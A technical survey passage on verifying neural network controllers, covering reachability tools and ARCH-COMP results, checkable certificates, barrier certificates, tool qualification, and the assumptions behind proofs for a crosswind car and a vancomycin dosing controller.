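If states below −1 are unsafe and the system can actually reach −1.5 after 20 steps, the first tool would put the lower edge at about −0.35 and report the system as safe. If the bug occurred only at the first step, the loss would grow to 0.12 by step 20 with a factor of 1.1, but shrink to 0.003 with a factor of 0.9. This calculation includes no other errors. In a real tool, a set that is missing some states can also make the next bounds on the network too narrow, because the tool does not account for the network's outputs on the missing states.

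Such bugs are hard to notice because the computed sets are normally larger than necessary. Developers often plot simulated runs on top of the set, and a run outside it would reveal a bug. But if the set extends 0.5 units further than necessary, a bug that shrinks it by 0.3 units still leaves every simulated run inside.

The harmless kind of error, which makes the set too large, also accumulates. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) points out that a controller that reacts more often usually performs better, but the tool then needs more steps to cover the same time, so it can prove safety for a smaller range of states. In ARCH-COMP's spacecraft docking problem, simulated runs look stable while CORA's set grows until it is useless. Reachability tools usually give guarantees only for a limited time, and their performance drops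 rapidly as that time increases, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*.

### What ARCH-COMP can and cannot detect

ARCH-COMP has had a category for neural controllers since 2019. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and the newer immrax tried 12 problems on the same server. NNV took part in 2025. All the networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons. For each problem, a tool reports that it has verified the property, falsified it or failed to decide. The organisers do not rank the tools, and they have no equivalent of VNN-COMP's 150-point penalty for a wrong answer.

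These are some of the 2026 results:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Single pendulum | Verified | Verified | Verified | Falsified |
| Attitude control | Verified | Verified | Verified | Falsified |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Unknown | Verified | Verified | No entry |
| Quadrotor | Verified | Verified | Unknown | No entry |
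| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No entry | Unknown | No entry |

The two contradictions had already appeared in 2025. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to a difference in the models. In the other tools' models, the controller holds each output until the next reading, while in immrax's model it reacts continuously. This explanation is convincing for the single pendulum. With continuous feedback, a simulated run from a corner of the starting set does not reach the safe range in time, so all four tools may be correct for the systems they model.

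The attitude control result is less clear. Both years' reports list immrax's verdict as "falsified" in the results table, but the accompanying text says that immrax verified the problem. The problem's description is also confusing, because it requires the system to avoid an unsafe set for three seconds and then says that the goal is to show that this requirement does not hold. The disagreement could come from the model, a misread requirement or a reporting error. Any of these could lead a user to trust the wrong claim, even if the set arithmetic is correct.

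Neither report identifies an unsound result. This is weak evidence that there are none because, as in VNN-COMP, only another tool's counterexample would expose a false proof, and some of the tools share code. NNV uses CORA for nonlinear plants, so an error in CORA's integrator could affect both. CROWN-Reach gets its network bounds from auto_LiRPA, the library that had the pooling bug.

ARCH-COMP checks that results are repeatable. Holzinger and Ladner (2026) explain in *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* that each team packages its tool to run on the competition's server, then inspects the log and results itself before publishing them. A team that gets an unexpected result can revise its submission and try again. This lets outsiders rerun the tools later, but repeatability does not rule out a bug that produces the same false proof every time.

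A "verified" entry may also cover less than the problem asks. CORA verified a problem about balancing a pole on a cart for a starting set with only 40% of the original width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the volume. In another problem, a system of nine networks gives a pilot instructions to climb or descend. The pilot can choose from up to three accelerations at each of ten steps, so there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. CORA and CROWN-Reach test only two strategies, always choosing the middle acceleration and always choosing the one that brings the plane closer to the other aircraft. For one starting climb rate, both tools verify the first strategy and falsify the second. JuliaReach tests only the first, so its table shows that climb rate only as verified.

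### Checking the integrator

One way to avoid trusting an integrator is to prove it correct. Fabian Immler did this in Isabelle for a solver that combines a standard numerical method with zonotopes and outward rounding. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (2018) describes how he used it to confirm the computations behind a famous theorem about chaos in a simplified weather model. Users of the solver have to trust Isabelle, its code generator and the compiler, but not the numerical code. The proof applies to only one implementation, so developers who adopt a faster algorithm have to prove that correct too. The solver also does not handle neural networks.

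Qian and Platzer chose to check each result, as SAT solvers do, and presented the first certificate format for reachable sets. A certificate lists the Taylor models for all the time steps along with the data needed to check them. The checker repeats the error test for each step and confirms that the set at the end of one step fits inside the starting set of the next. It also confirms that the whole chain implies a safety property the user wrote, so the user doesn't have to read the certificate, which can be hundreds of megabytes long.

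They built two checkers. One is a tactic for KeYmaera X that leaves the kernel unchanged. The kernel has no rule corresponding to the fixed-point theorem, so the tactic uses a rule about strict inequalities instead. If the error starts strictly inside its bounds, and staying within the bounds always implies being strictly inside them, then the error never reaches the bounds and so never crosses them. The other checker is a compiled program written and proved correct in Lean.

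Qian and Platzer took ten problems without neural networks from past ARCH-COMP editions and obtained 17 certificates from three tools. The Lean checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all four from Flow* and all five from JuliaReach. The first step failed the error test in eight of the nine rejected certificates.

A rejected set might still enclose the true solutions, even though the tool's argument for it fails. But the rejections led Qian and Platzer to faults in the two implementations, and they used those faults to construct other problems where the computed sets were unsound. These examples are much stronger evidence than the competition's tables. Four months earlier, the ARCH-COMP report had described JuliaReach's plant algorithm as sound, and CROWN-Reach uses Flow* for its plants. This does not show that any particular verdict on a neural controller was false, but agreement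 between these tools is no longer a good reason to believe one.

Checking is affordable in Lean and hardly practical in KeYmaera X:

| Problem | Steps | Certificate | Lean checker | KeYmaera X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 372 | 5.7 MB | 16 s | Not practical |
| Two coupled oscillators | 1,427 | 229 MB | 399 s | Not practical |
| Robertson chemical reaction, easiest version | 10,001 | 61 MB | 103 s | 459 s for the first 10 steps |
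| Robertson chemical reaction, hardest version | 134,888 | 767 MB | 1,833 s | 517 s for the first 10 steps |

KeYmaera X would take about five days on the easier Robertson problem if it continued at the rate of its first ten steps. It sends even simple calculations with concrete numbers to Mathematica or Z3. The Lean checker avoids these tools, but Lean accepts the compiled program's answer without rebuilding the proof in its kernel. Users therefore have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime.

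The format covers only plants with polynomial equations. That includes the cruise-control problem, but the equations for the pendulums and the quadrotor contain sines and cosines, which someone would first have to rewrite with extra variables. More importantly, the format does not cover the network. A certificate for the whole closed loop would also have to justify the bounds on the network's output in every control period, perhaps with certificates like Marabou's, and show that the plant received those outputs correctly scaled.

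### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* is a function B that assigns a number to each state and can be used to prove safety without following the system through time. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives three conditions for B. It must be at least zero in every starting state and below zero in every unsafe state. Wherever B is at least zero, it may fall only at a limited rate, and that limit must drop to zero as B does. A system that starts with B at or above zero can then never reach an unsafe state.

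Take a plant with x′ = x + u, where u is the output of a network N. The state starts between −1 and 1, and reaching 2 or −2 is unsafe. A possible barrier is B = 2.25 − x². It is at least 1.25 in the starting states and at most −1.75 in the unsafe ones. B changes at the rate −2x(x + N(x)), so if it may fall no faster than its own current value, the third condition is

−2x(x + N(x)) + 2.25 − x² ≥ 0 for all x between −1.5 and 1.5.

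A solver can look for a value of x that violates this. If the network computes N(x) = −2x, the left side is x² + 2.25, which is never negative, so the solver should answer unsat. That answer proves safety for all future time, without an integrator or a chain of sets in which errors could build up. The user still has to trust the solver and the encoding. Like immrax, the conditions also assume that the controller reacts continuously, so they would have to be different for a controller that holds its output for 0.1 seconds.

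B can be found by an untrusted method. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how researchers train another neural network on samples of the system's behaviour to serve as B, then check the conditions with an SMT solver. If the solver finds a counterexample, they usually add it to the training data and try again.

The drawback is the size of the final check, which has to cover the whole range of states. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple method that tests the conditions on a grid of points. If 100 points are enough along each dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 points, and a twelve-dimensional one, like ARCH-COMP's quadrotor, needs 10²⁴. Better methods do not need a uniform grid, but the computation still tends to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

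Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the barrier while the system runs. At regular intervals, their monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach in the near future and tests the barrier conditions only in that region. If the conditions fail, the monitor warns early enough for a backup controller to take over, as long as each test finishes before the next is due. This takes much less computation, but it no longer proves safety before deployment. It also brings a small reachability problem back into the trusted base, because the predicted region must contain the system's future states.

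### Tool qualification in aviation and cars

Regulated industries have rules on when engineers may rely on a tool. In aviation, the standard DO-330 applies when a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. It defines five levels, and the strictest are for tools that could put an error into the aircraft's software. A verifier can miss an error but cannot introduce one, so it normally falls under the lowest level, where the applicant mainly has to show that the tool meets its stated requirements in the setting where engineers will use it. If engineers also use its proofs to justify skipping other checks on the most critical software, it moves up one level, and its development also comes under review. A companion standard on formal methods, DO-333, also requires a justification that the method is sound. For cars, the need for qualification under ISO 26262 depends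 on whether a fault in the tool could lead to an unsafe product and how likely the developers are to notice it. If they are very likely to notice, the tool needs no qualification.

A separate checker can reduce the work required under both sets of rules. If a qualified checker verifies every result, the aviation rules no longer require developers to qualify the tool that found it, and under ISO 26262 the checker strongly supports the argument that someone would notice a fault. The work then shifts to a smaller, more stable program, and developers can change the search tool without starting again. But a checker helps only with the part of the claim that it checks. With Qian and Platzer's format, an applicant could avoid qualifying the integrator for a polynomial plant, but would still have to account for the code that bounds the network, scales its outputs and connects the control periods.

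## Two neural controllers proved safe for all time and what the proofs trust

Reachability tools follow a controller and its plant forward in time, so their guarantees end after a fixed number of steps. An *infinite-horizon guarantee*, a proof that a property holds at every future time, usually needs induction: showing that the system starts in a safe set of states and that every step from a state in the set stays in the set. Proof assistants are good at induction but not at reasoning about a trained network's weights.

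The *compositional method* divides the work. Somebody finds a condition ψ that concerns only the controller. A network verifier proves that the network N meets ψ, and a proof assistant proves that the whole system is safe with any controller that meets ψ. Daggitt and colleagues write the two halves as

ψ(N)  and  for every f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

Here Φ is the safety property, S is the ordinary software around the network, and W is a model of the physical world. Substituting N for f gives the result, Φ(W(S(N))). The substitution is a single line of logic, but the two halves of the proof come from different programs with different input languages, and it is valid only if ψ means the same thing in both.

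### VerSAILLE and its proof on paper

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presented VerSAILLE, a method that takes ψ from an existing KeYmaera X proof. In the paper's running example, one car follows another, and KeYmaera X proves that a deliberately loose controller keeps the car from hitting the one ahead. This controller may always brake as hard as it can, and it may coast or choose another acceleration if the gap and the relative speed satisfy certain inequalities. ModelPlex turns these rules into a formula for the permitted commands.

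VerSAILLE uses a verifier to test all possible commands before the car drives, whereas the robot's sandbox monitored commands while the robot ran. The verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant of the KeYmaera X proof but in which the network's command breaks the rules. If it returns unsat, the network only does what the loose controller could also have done, so that controller's safety proof covers the network for as long as the car drives.

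These formulas often contain products and powers, which most network verifiers cannot handle, so Teuber and colleagues wrote N³V, a tool that encloses each nonlinear condition between linear ones and passes the resulting pieces to the verifier nnenum. When nnenum finds a counterexample, the SMT solver Z3 checks whether it also violates the original condition.

They tried this on eight networks, each with 270 ReLUs, that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. For an intruder in level flight, the two networks used after the advice "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and the other six were not. In one case, advice to climb was reversed, and the aircraft nearly collided six seconds later. Each analysis took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours.

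The two positive results depend on the KeYmaera X proof, N³V and nnenum. The judges of the 2026 network competition counted 58 wrong answers against nnenum. The "do not climb" result also depends on Z3, because only checking the curved conditions could rule out the remaining counterexamples. VerSAILLE's soundness theorem assumes that the network verifier is sound.

The theorem that joins the halves is proved on paper. It uses a *mirror*, a program in KeYmaera X's language that behaves exactly like the network, so that language can at least express the claim that the car is safe under the network's control. But no machine checks that N³V tested the same formula that KeYmaera X's proof needs. Daggitt and colleagues, who include Teuber, name this as the weakness of the earlier work.

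### One specification for both halves

Vehicle, the specification language designed to close the embedding gap, is also meant to remove this manual step. Its compiler turns a single statement of ψ into both queries for Marabou and a file for a proof assistant, in which ψ appears as a known fact about the network. The compiler can also produce a training objective that penalises violations of ψ. Training on this objective does not guarantee that the network meets ψ, so users do not have to trust this part of the compiler.

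The network itself stays outside the proof assistant, which represents it only as a name for some function with the right number of inputs and outputs. Daggitt and colleagues argue that including the network would be impractical, because networks can have millions of parameters and PyTorch has 3,500 kinds of operation. Earlier attempts to put trained networks into Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra supported only three kinds.

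Vehicle stores a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the network file, to detect whether someone has retrained the network after the proof. Agda, one of the proof assistants Vehicle supports, rechecks a file several times a minute while a user is working. Running Marabou each time would be far too slow, so Agda calls Vehicle to compare hashes instead. The versions for Isabelle and Imandra do not have this protection yet.

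### The crosswind car

The example that comes with Vehicle is based on a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore posed in 1990 with a hand-written controller. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25, and the wind changes by at most 1 per time step. The neural controller N receives the current and previous readings and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The car must never be more than 3 metres from the centre line.

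Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, gives the update rules. Let *p* be the car's position, *v* its sideways velocity, *w* the wind and *s* the reading, and let a prime mark the value one step later:

- *w*′ = *w* + the change in the wind
- *p*′ = *p* + *v* + *w*′
- *s*′ = *p*′ + *e*′, where *e*′ is the sensor error
- *v*′ = *v* + N(*s*′, *s*)

The controller cannot measure the wind, but it can estimate how far the car has just drifted by subtracting the previous reading from the current one. If the readings are 1 and then 1.5, the car is drifting by about 0.5 per step and will be at about 2 next time. A change in velocity of −2 would bring it back to the centre. In general the ideal command is the previous reading minus twice the current one, here 1 − 3 = −2. The condition ψ allows the network to miss this ideal by less than 1.25:

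|N(*s*′, *s*) + 2*s*′ − *s*| < 1.25 whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

For the readings 1 and 1.5, any command between −3.25 and −0.75 will do.

The proof does not follow the position alone. It follows the sum *p* + *v* + *w*, which is where the car would be next if the wind stayed the same. After one step this sum is

*p*′ + *v*′ + *w*′ = *p*′ + (*v* + *w*′) + N(*s*′, *s*).

By the second update rule, *v* + *w*′ equals *p*′ − *p*. By ψ, the network's output is *s* − 2*s*′ + *d* for some *d* smaller than 1.25 in size. Replacing *s* by *p* + *e* and *s*′ by *p*′ + *e*′ gives

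2*p*′ − *p* + (*p* + *e*) − 2(*p*′ + *e*′) + *d* = *e* − 2*e*′ + *d*.

The positions cancel, and the remaining terms add up to at most 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2 in size. The wind can then change by 1 before the car moves, so the next position is within 3 of the centre and the next reading within 3.25. ψ applies in that range, so the same argument works for every later step. A car that starts at the centre with no wind, velocity or sensor error begins with a sum of 0.

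The number 1.25 includes no safety margin, because it is all that remains of the 3 metres after subtracting 1 for the wind and 0.75 for the two sensor errors. The car in the model is also a point, so a real car would need a wider road or a more accurate network.

This theorem doesn't limit the wind or the velocity. The wind may grow by 1 at every step forever, as long as the car's sideways velocity grows to match. A tool that enclosed each quantity separately would compute ever larger sets, but the induction uses only the sum. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a comfortable ride. With the worst sensor errors and gusts, a network that meets ψ could move the car from just inside one edge of the road to just inside the other in a single step.

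For Marabou, Vehicle has to translate ψ into the network's own units. The network expects inputs between 0 and 1, so the surrounding code adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8. The limits −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the scaled current and previous readings and *y* is the output, the first of Vehicle's two queries looks for inputs in that range with

16*x*₀ − 8*x*₁ + *y* ≤ 2.75.

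Undoing the scaling turns this into N(*s*′, *s*) + 2*s*′ − *s* ≤ −1.25, which violates ψ on the low side. The second query covers the high side. If Marabou returns unsat for both, the network meets ψ. Daggitt and colleagues completed the safety proof in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra.

### The vancomycin controller

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little fails to cure the patient, and too much can damage the kidneys. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) cite a study that reported kidney damage in 31.7% of patients treated with the drug. They used Vehicle and Rocq to prove that a neural controller never raises the drug's concentration in the blood above a fixed limit. Daggitt and colleagues describe the same case and believe it is the first proof of this kind for a continuous system in a general-purpose proof assistant.

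The network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and uses only ReLUs. Its training data came from a rule-based program that dosed 50 simulated patients every 12 hours for 24 days. Nobody has evaluated how well the network treats patients, since its purpose was to show that a network can meet the specification.

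The physical model treats the body as a single container of volume *V*. The patient swallows a dose *D*, which enters the blood at a rate set by the constant *k*ₐ and leaves it at a rate set by *k*ₑ. After time *t*, the dose contributes

C(*D*, *t*) = *D* · *k*ₐ / (*V*(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ)) · (e^(−*k*ₑ*t*) − e^(−*k*ₐ*t*))

to the concentration. This rises to a single peak at time ln(*k*ₐ/*k*ₑ)/(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ) and then falls. The total is the sum of the contributions of all doses so far. Sirman and colleagues call this sum an overestimate, on the grounds that the body removes the drug faster when there is more of it. But the equation already assumes that removal is proportional to the concentration, and under that assumption the contributions add up exactly. The sum therefore contains no hidden safety margin.

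The condition ψ requires the current concentration *c* plus the peak concentration from the new dose to be at most the limit. In the Rocq file that Vehicle generated, *k*ₐ is 4.5, *k*ₑ is 3.5, *V* is 10 and the limit is 30. Each unit of drug then adds 0.0415 at its peak, so ψ becomes *c* + 0.0415 × dose ≤ 30. A patient with a concentration of 10 may receive at most about 482 units.

For a given patient, ψ is a linear condition on the network, as Marabou requires, even though the drug's behaviour over time is nonlinear. The nonlinearity is in the factor 0.0415, which depends on exponentials that Vehicle cannot express exactly. The user therefore supplies fractions slightly above and below the exponentials, and Rocq proves that the true values lie between them.

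The proof is by induction on the doses and requires the time between doses to be at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak. When the controller chooses a new dose, all the earlier ones are therefore past their peaks, and their total can only fall from its present value *c*. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so by ψ the combined total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines, most of them about derivatives, continuity and the location of the peak, and uses about 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries.

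### What the theorem depends on

Rocq's kernel checks the whole induction but not Marabou's result that the network meets ψ, which enters the Rocq file as an axiom. This dependence is a little more visible in the Isabelle version, where the result is an explicit assumption of every theorem that uses it.

A false axiom normally lets a proof assistant prove anything, but the damage here would be more limited. In Rocq, the network is only a name, and some functions do meet ψ, such as one that always prescribes a tiny dose. If Marabou were wrong, Rocq's theorem would still be true of those functions, but it wouldn't apply to the network in the pump.

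The axiom must also match what Marabou checked, which depends on Vehicle. Vehicle's links to training and verification tools consist of about 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python, some of which are only for training. Another 720 lines generate the Rocq file. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues report an Agda proof that the translation into verifier queries is correct, but they had not formalised the translation into proof assistants. The 2026 work adds an argument on paper for one stage of the second translation, assuming that Vehicle's type checker works. Daggitt and colleagues consider a mismatch between Vehicle and a proof assistant unlikely because Vehicle's language is so small.

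The paper's appendix contains an error in generated code. The scaling for the crosswind car should be (reading + 4)/8, as it is in the generated Agda file. The generated Rocq file omits the brackets around the addition, so the formula means reading + 4/8. A reading of 3.25 becomes 3.75 instead of 0.90625, and the axiom then covers inputs that Marabou never examined. The Rocq proof can still succeed, because Rocq accepts the axiom without checking where it came from.

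The patient's constants are another source of error. The command Daggitt and colleagues print for running Marabou sets *k*ₐ to 3.5 and *k*ₑ to 4.5, while the generated file has the two values swapped. This is probably a slip in the text, since the fractions in the file fit the file's own constants. A real mix-up would matter, because a dose of 920 peaks at 29.7 with the constants in the command and at 38.2 with those in the file.

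The Rocq proof holds for any positive *k*ₐ, *k*ₑ and *V*, provided *k*ₐ and *k*ₑ differ. Marabou's check, however, is for one set of values, so a patient with different constants needs a new run. The constants can also change during treatment. The kidneys clear vancomycin, and vancomycin can harm the kidneys. These are the peaks, according to the formula, of a dose of 720, which ψ allows for a patient with no drug in the blood and the constants in the file:

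| Patient | *k*ₐ | *k*ₑ | Peak concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the generated file | 4.5 | 3.5 | 29.9 |
| Same patient, elimination half as fast | 4.5 | 1.75 | 39.5 |

The volume *V* raises a similar problem. The simulation that produced the training data adjusts it to each patient's age and weight, but ψ uses a single value, because a volume that varied with the network's inputs would make ψ nonlinear.

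ψ also covers only patients whose temperature is between 36.5 and 40 °C and whose white blood cell count is between 7.5 and 20 thousand per microlitre. The theorem treats these readings as fixed. Sirman and colleagues point out that changes in them do not matter, because ψ holds for every combination in the range. But many healthy people have a count below 7.5, so a patient who recovers may leave the range, and there the network could prescribe anything. The device would have to stop, or replace such readings with the nearest permitted value.

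The drug model is a strong simplification. Sirman and colleagues chose a single compartment to keep the proof manageable and say that the method suits any drug taken by mouth. But hospitals usually give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections. nlmixr2's *Alqahtani 2018 vancomycin* describes a two-compartment model of 28 heart-surgery patients given 30-minute infusions. The induction might still work with that model, since it mainly needs each dose to peak once and then decline. It fits less well with the treatment in Deschepper (2026), *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion*, where there are no separate doses to add up.

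Finally, Vehicle treats the network as a calculation with real numbers, while the device will round.

### Checking the specification against its own files

Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorem may not mean what it seems to mean. It allows the patient's blood to contain some of the drug at the start, up to the limit. The controller uses this initial concentration to choose the first dose. But the function that computes the total, both in the formulas and in the Rocq code, adds up only the doses the controller has given. Whatever remains of the initial drug is therefore missing from the total and from the reading on which the controller bases its second dose.

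Suppose the limit is 30 and the patient starts at 20. By the second dose, 10 of that remains and the first dose contributes another 5, so the true concentration is 15. In the theorem, the controller reads 5 and may give a dose that peaks at 25. The true concentration could then approach 40, and the theorem would still be true, because it limits only the drug from the controller's own doses.

A real device would measure 15 and, by ψ, choose a smaller dose, so the omission is in the theorem and probably not in the controller. It looks easy to repair by adding a term for the initial drug, *c*·e^(−*k*ₑ*t*), to the total. If the patient has already absorbed that drug, the term only falls, and the same induction works with the same ψ. With the constants in the generated file, the omission hardly matters because less than 0.1% of the initial drug is left after one dosing interval, but it would matter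 in a patient who clears the drug slowly.

The signs in the explanation of ψ are also wrong, though those in the specification file are right. If *k*ₑ is smaller than *k*ₐ, the fraction in the formula for C and the difference of exponentials are both positive, but Sirman and colleagues write that both are negative. With *k*ₐ = 4.5 and *k*ₑ = 3.5, the denominator contains 4.5 − 3.5 = 1, and the exponentials at the peak are about 0.415 and 0.323. The signs determine whether a safe estimate needs the higher or the lower fraction for each exponential. The file correctly uses the higher one for the first exponential and the lower one for the second, which overestimates the peak. Following the prose instead would underestimate it by about 0.1%. Rocq would probably have exposed this mistake, because the proof has to derive the exact condition from the approximate one.

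ψ requires the total to be at most 30, so a counterexample is a case in which the total exceeds 30. Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, so Vehicle relaxes the query to a total of 30 or more. This relaxation is sound in the usual sense, because every real counterexample still satisfies the relaxed query, so if Marabou finds nothing, ψ holds. The relaxation can only add false counterexamples, which makes the check incomplete. Sirman and colleagues call it unsound, but they may have used the word as fuzzing papers do, for any wrong answer, including a false "sat".

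It does make ψ impossible to verify as written. At a concentration of exactly 30, the only permitted dose is zero, so the total is exactly 30. Marabou would report this harmless case as a counterexample every time. Sirman and colleagues therefore split ψ into two conditions. Up to a concentration of 29.7, the total must stay strictly below 30. Between 29.7 and 30, the dose must be below a small threshold, 0.001 in the generated file, and the proof treats any dose below it as zero. They proved in Rocq that the two conditions together imply the original ψ. The pump would also have to round these small doses to zero, although ignoring a dose of 0.001 would change the concentration by only 0.00004.

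Tightening the query would be a soundness problem. CAISAR, which also passes specifications to Marabou, once replaced "greater than *c*" with "at least *c* plus epsilon", for a small epsilon, according to a comment in its older code on Frama-C's server. If the inequality describes counterexamples, Marabou will miss any whose value exceeds *c* by less than epsilon.

### What a checked certificate would change

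The largest gap in the vancomycin proof is the axiom, and Marabou's certificates could help close it. Sirman and colleagues propose formalising a certificate language in a proof assistant, so that Vehicle could deliver a proof instead of an axiom. They point to SMTCoq as a model because it already does this for SMT solvers. Daggitt and colleagues describe how this could work in Isabelle, where the user would replace the unnamed function with the actual network and use the imported proof to discharge the assumption.

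This would require the proof assistant to contain the network after all. That seems feasible for the vancomycin controller, because it has only about 9,000 parameters. Its 193 ReLUs are somewhat more than the 137 in the largest network whose certificates the verified checker in Imandra has handled. Daggitt and colleagues' own objection still applies to networks with millions of parameters.

Where the certificate is checked also matters. If a separate program confirmed Marabou's certificate and Vehicle then wrote the same axiom as before, nobody would have to trust Marabou's search, but the missing brackets in the crosswind file would go unnoticed. The certificate would be valid for the correct scaling, while the axiom in Rocq would use a different one. If Rocq instead had to derive ψ from the network's weights and the certificate, this mismatch would make the derivation fail. Only the second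 arrangement removes most of Vehicle from the trusted base.

Even with a certificate for ψ, the theorem would still omit the initial drug, the constants would not change for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the single-compartment model would still need justification. The crosswind proof accounts for sensor error by using a stricter ψ, but the vancomycin proof assumes that every concentration reading is exact. If a reading could be 1 too low, a controller that meets ψ could still take a patient's concentration to 31.
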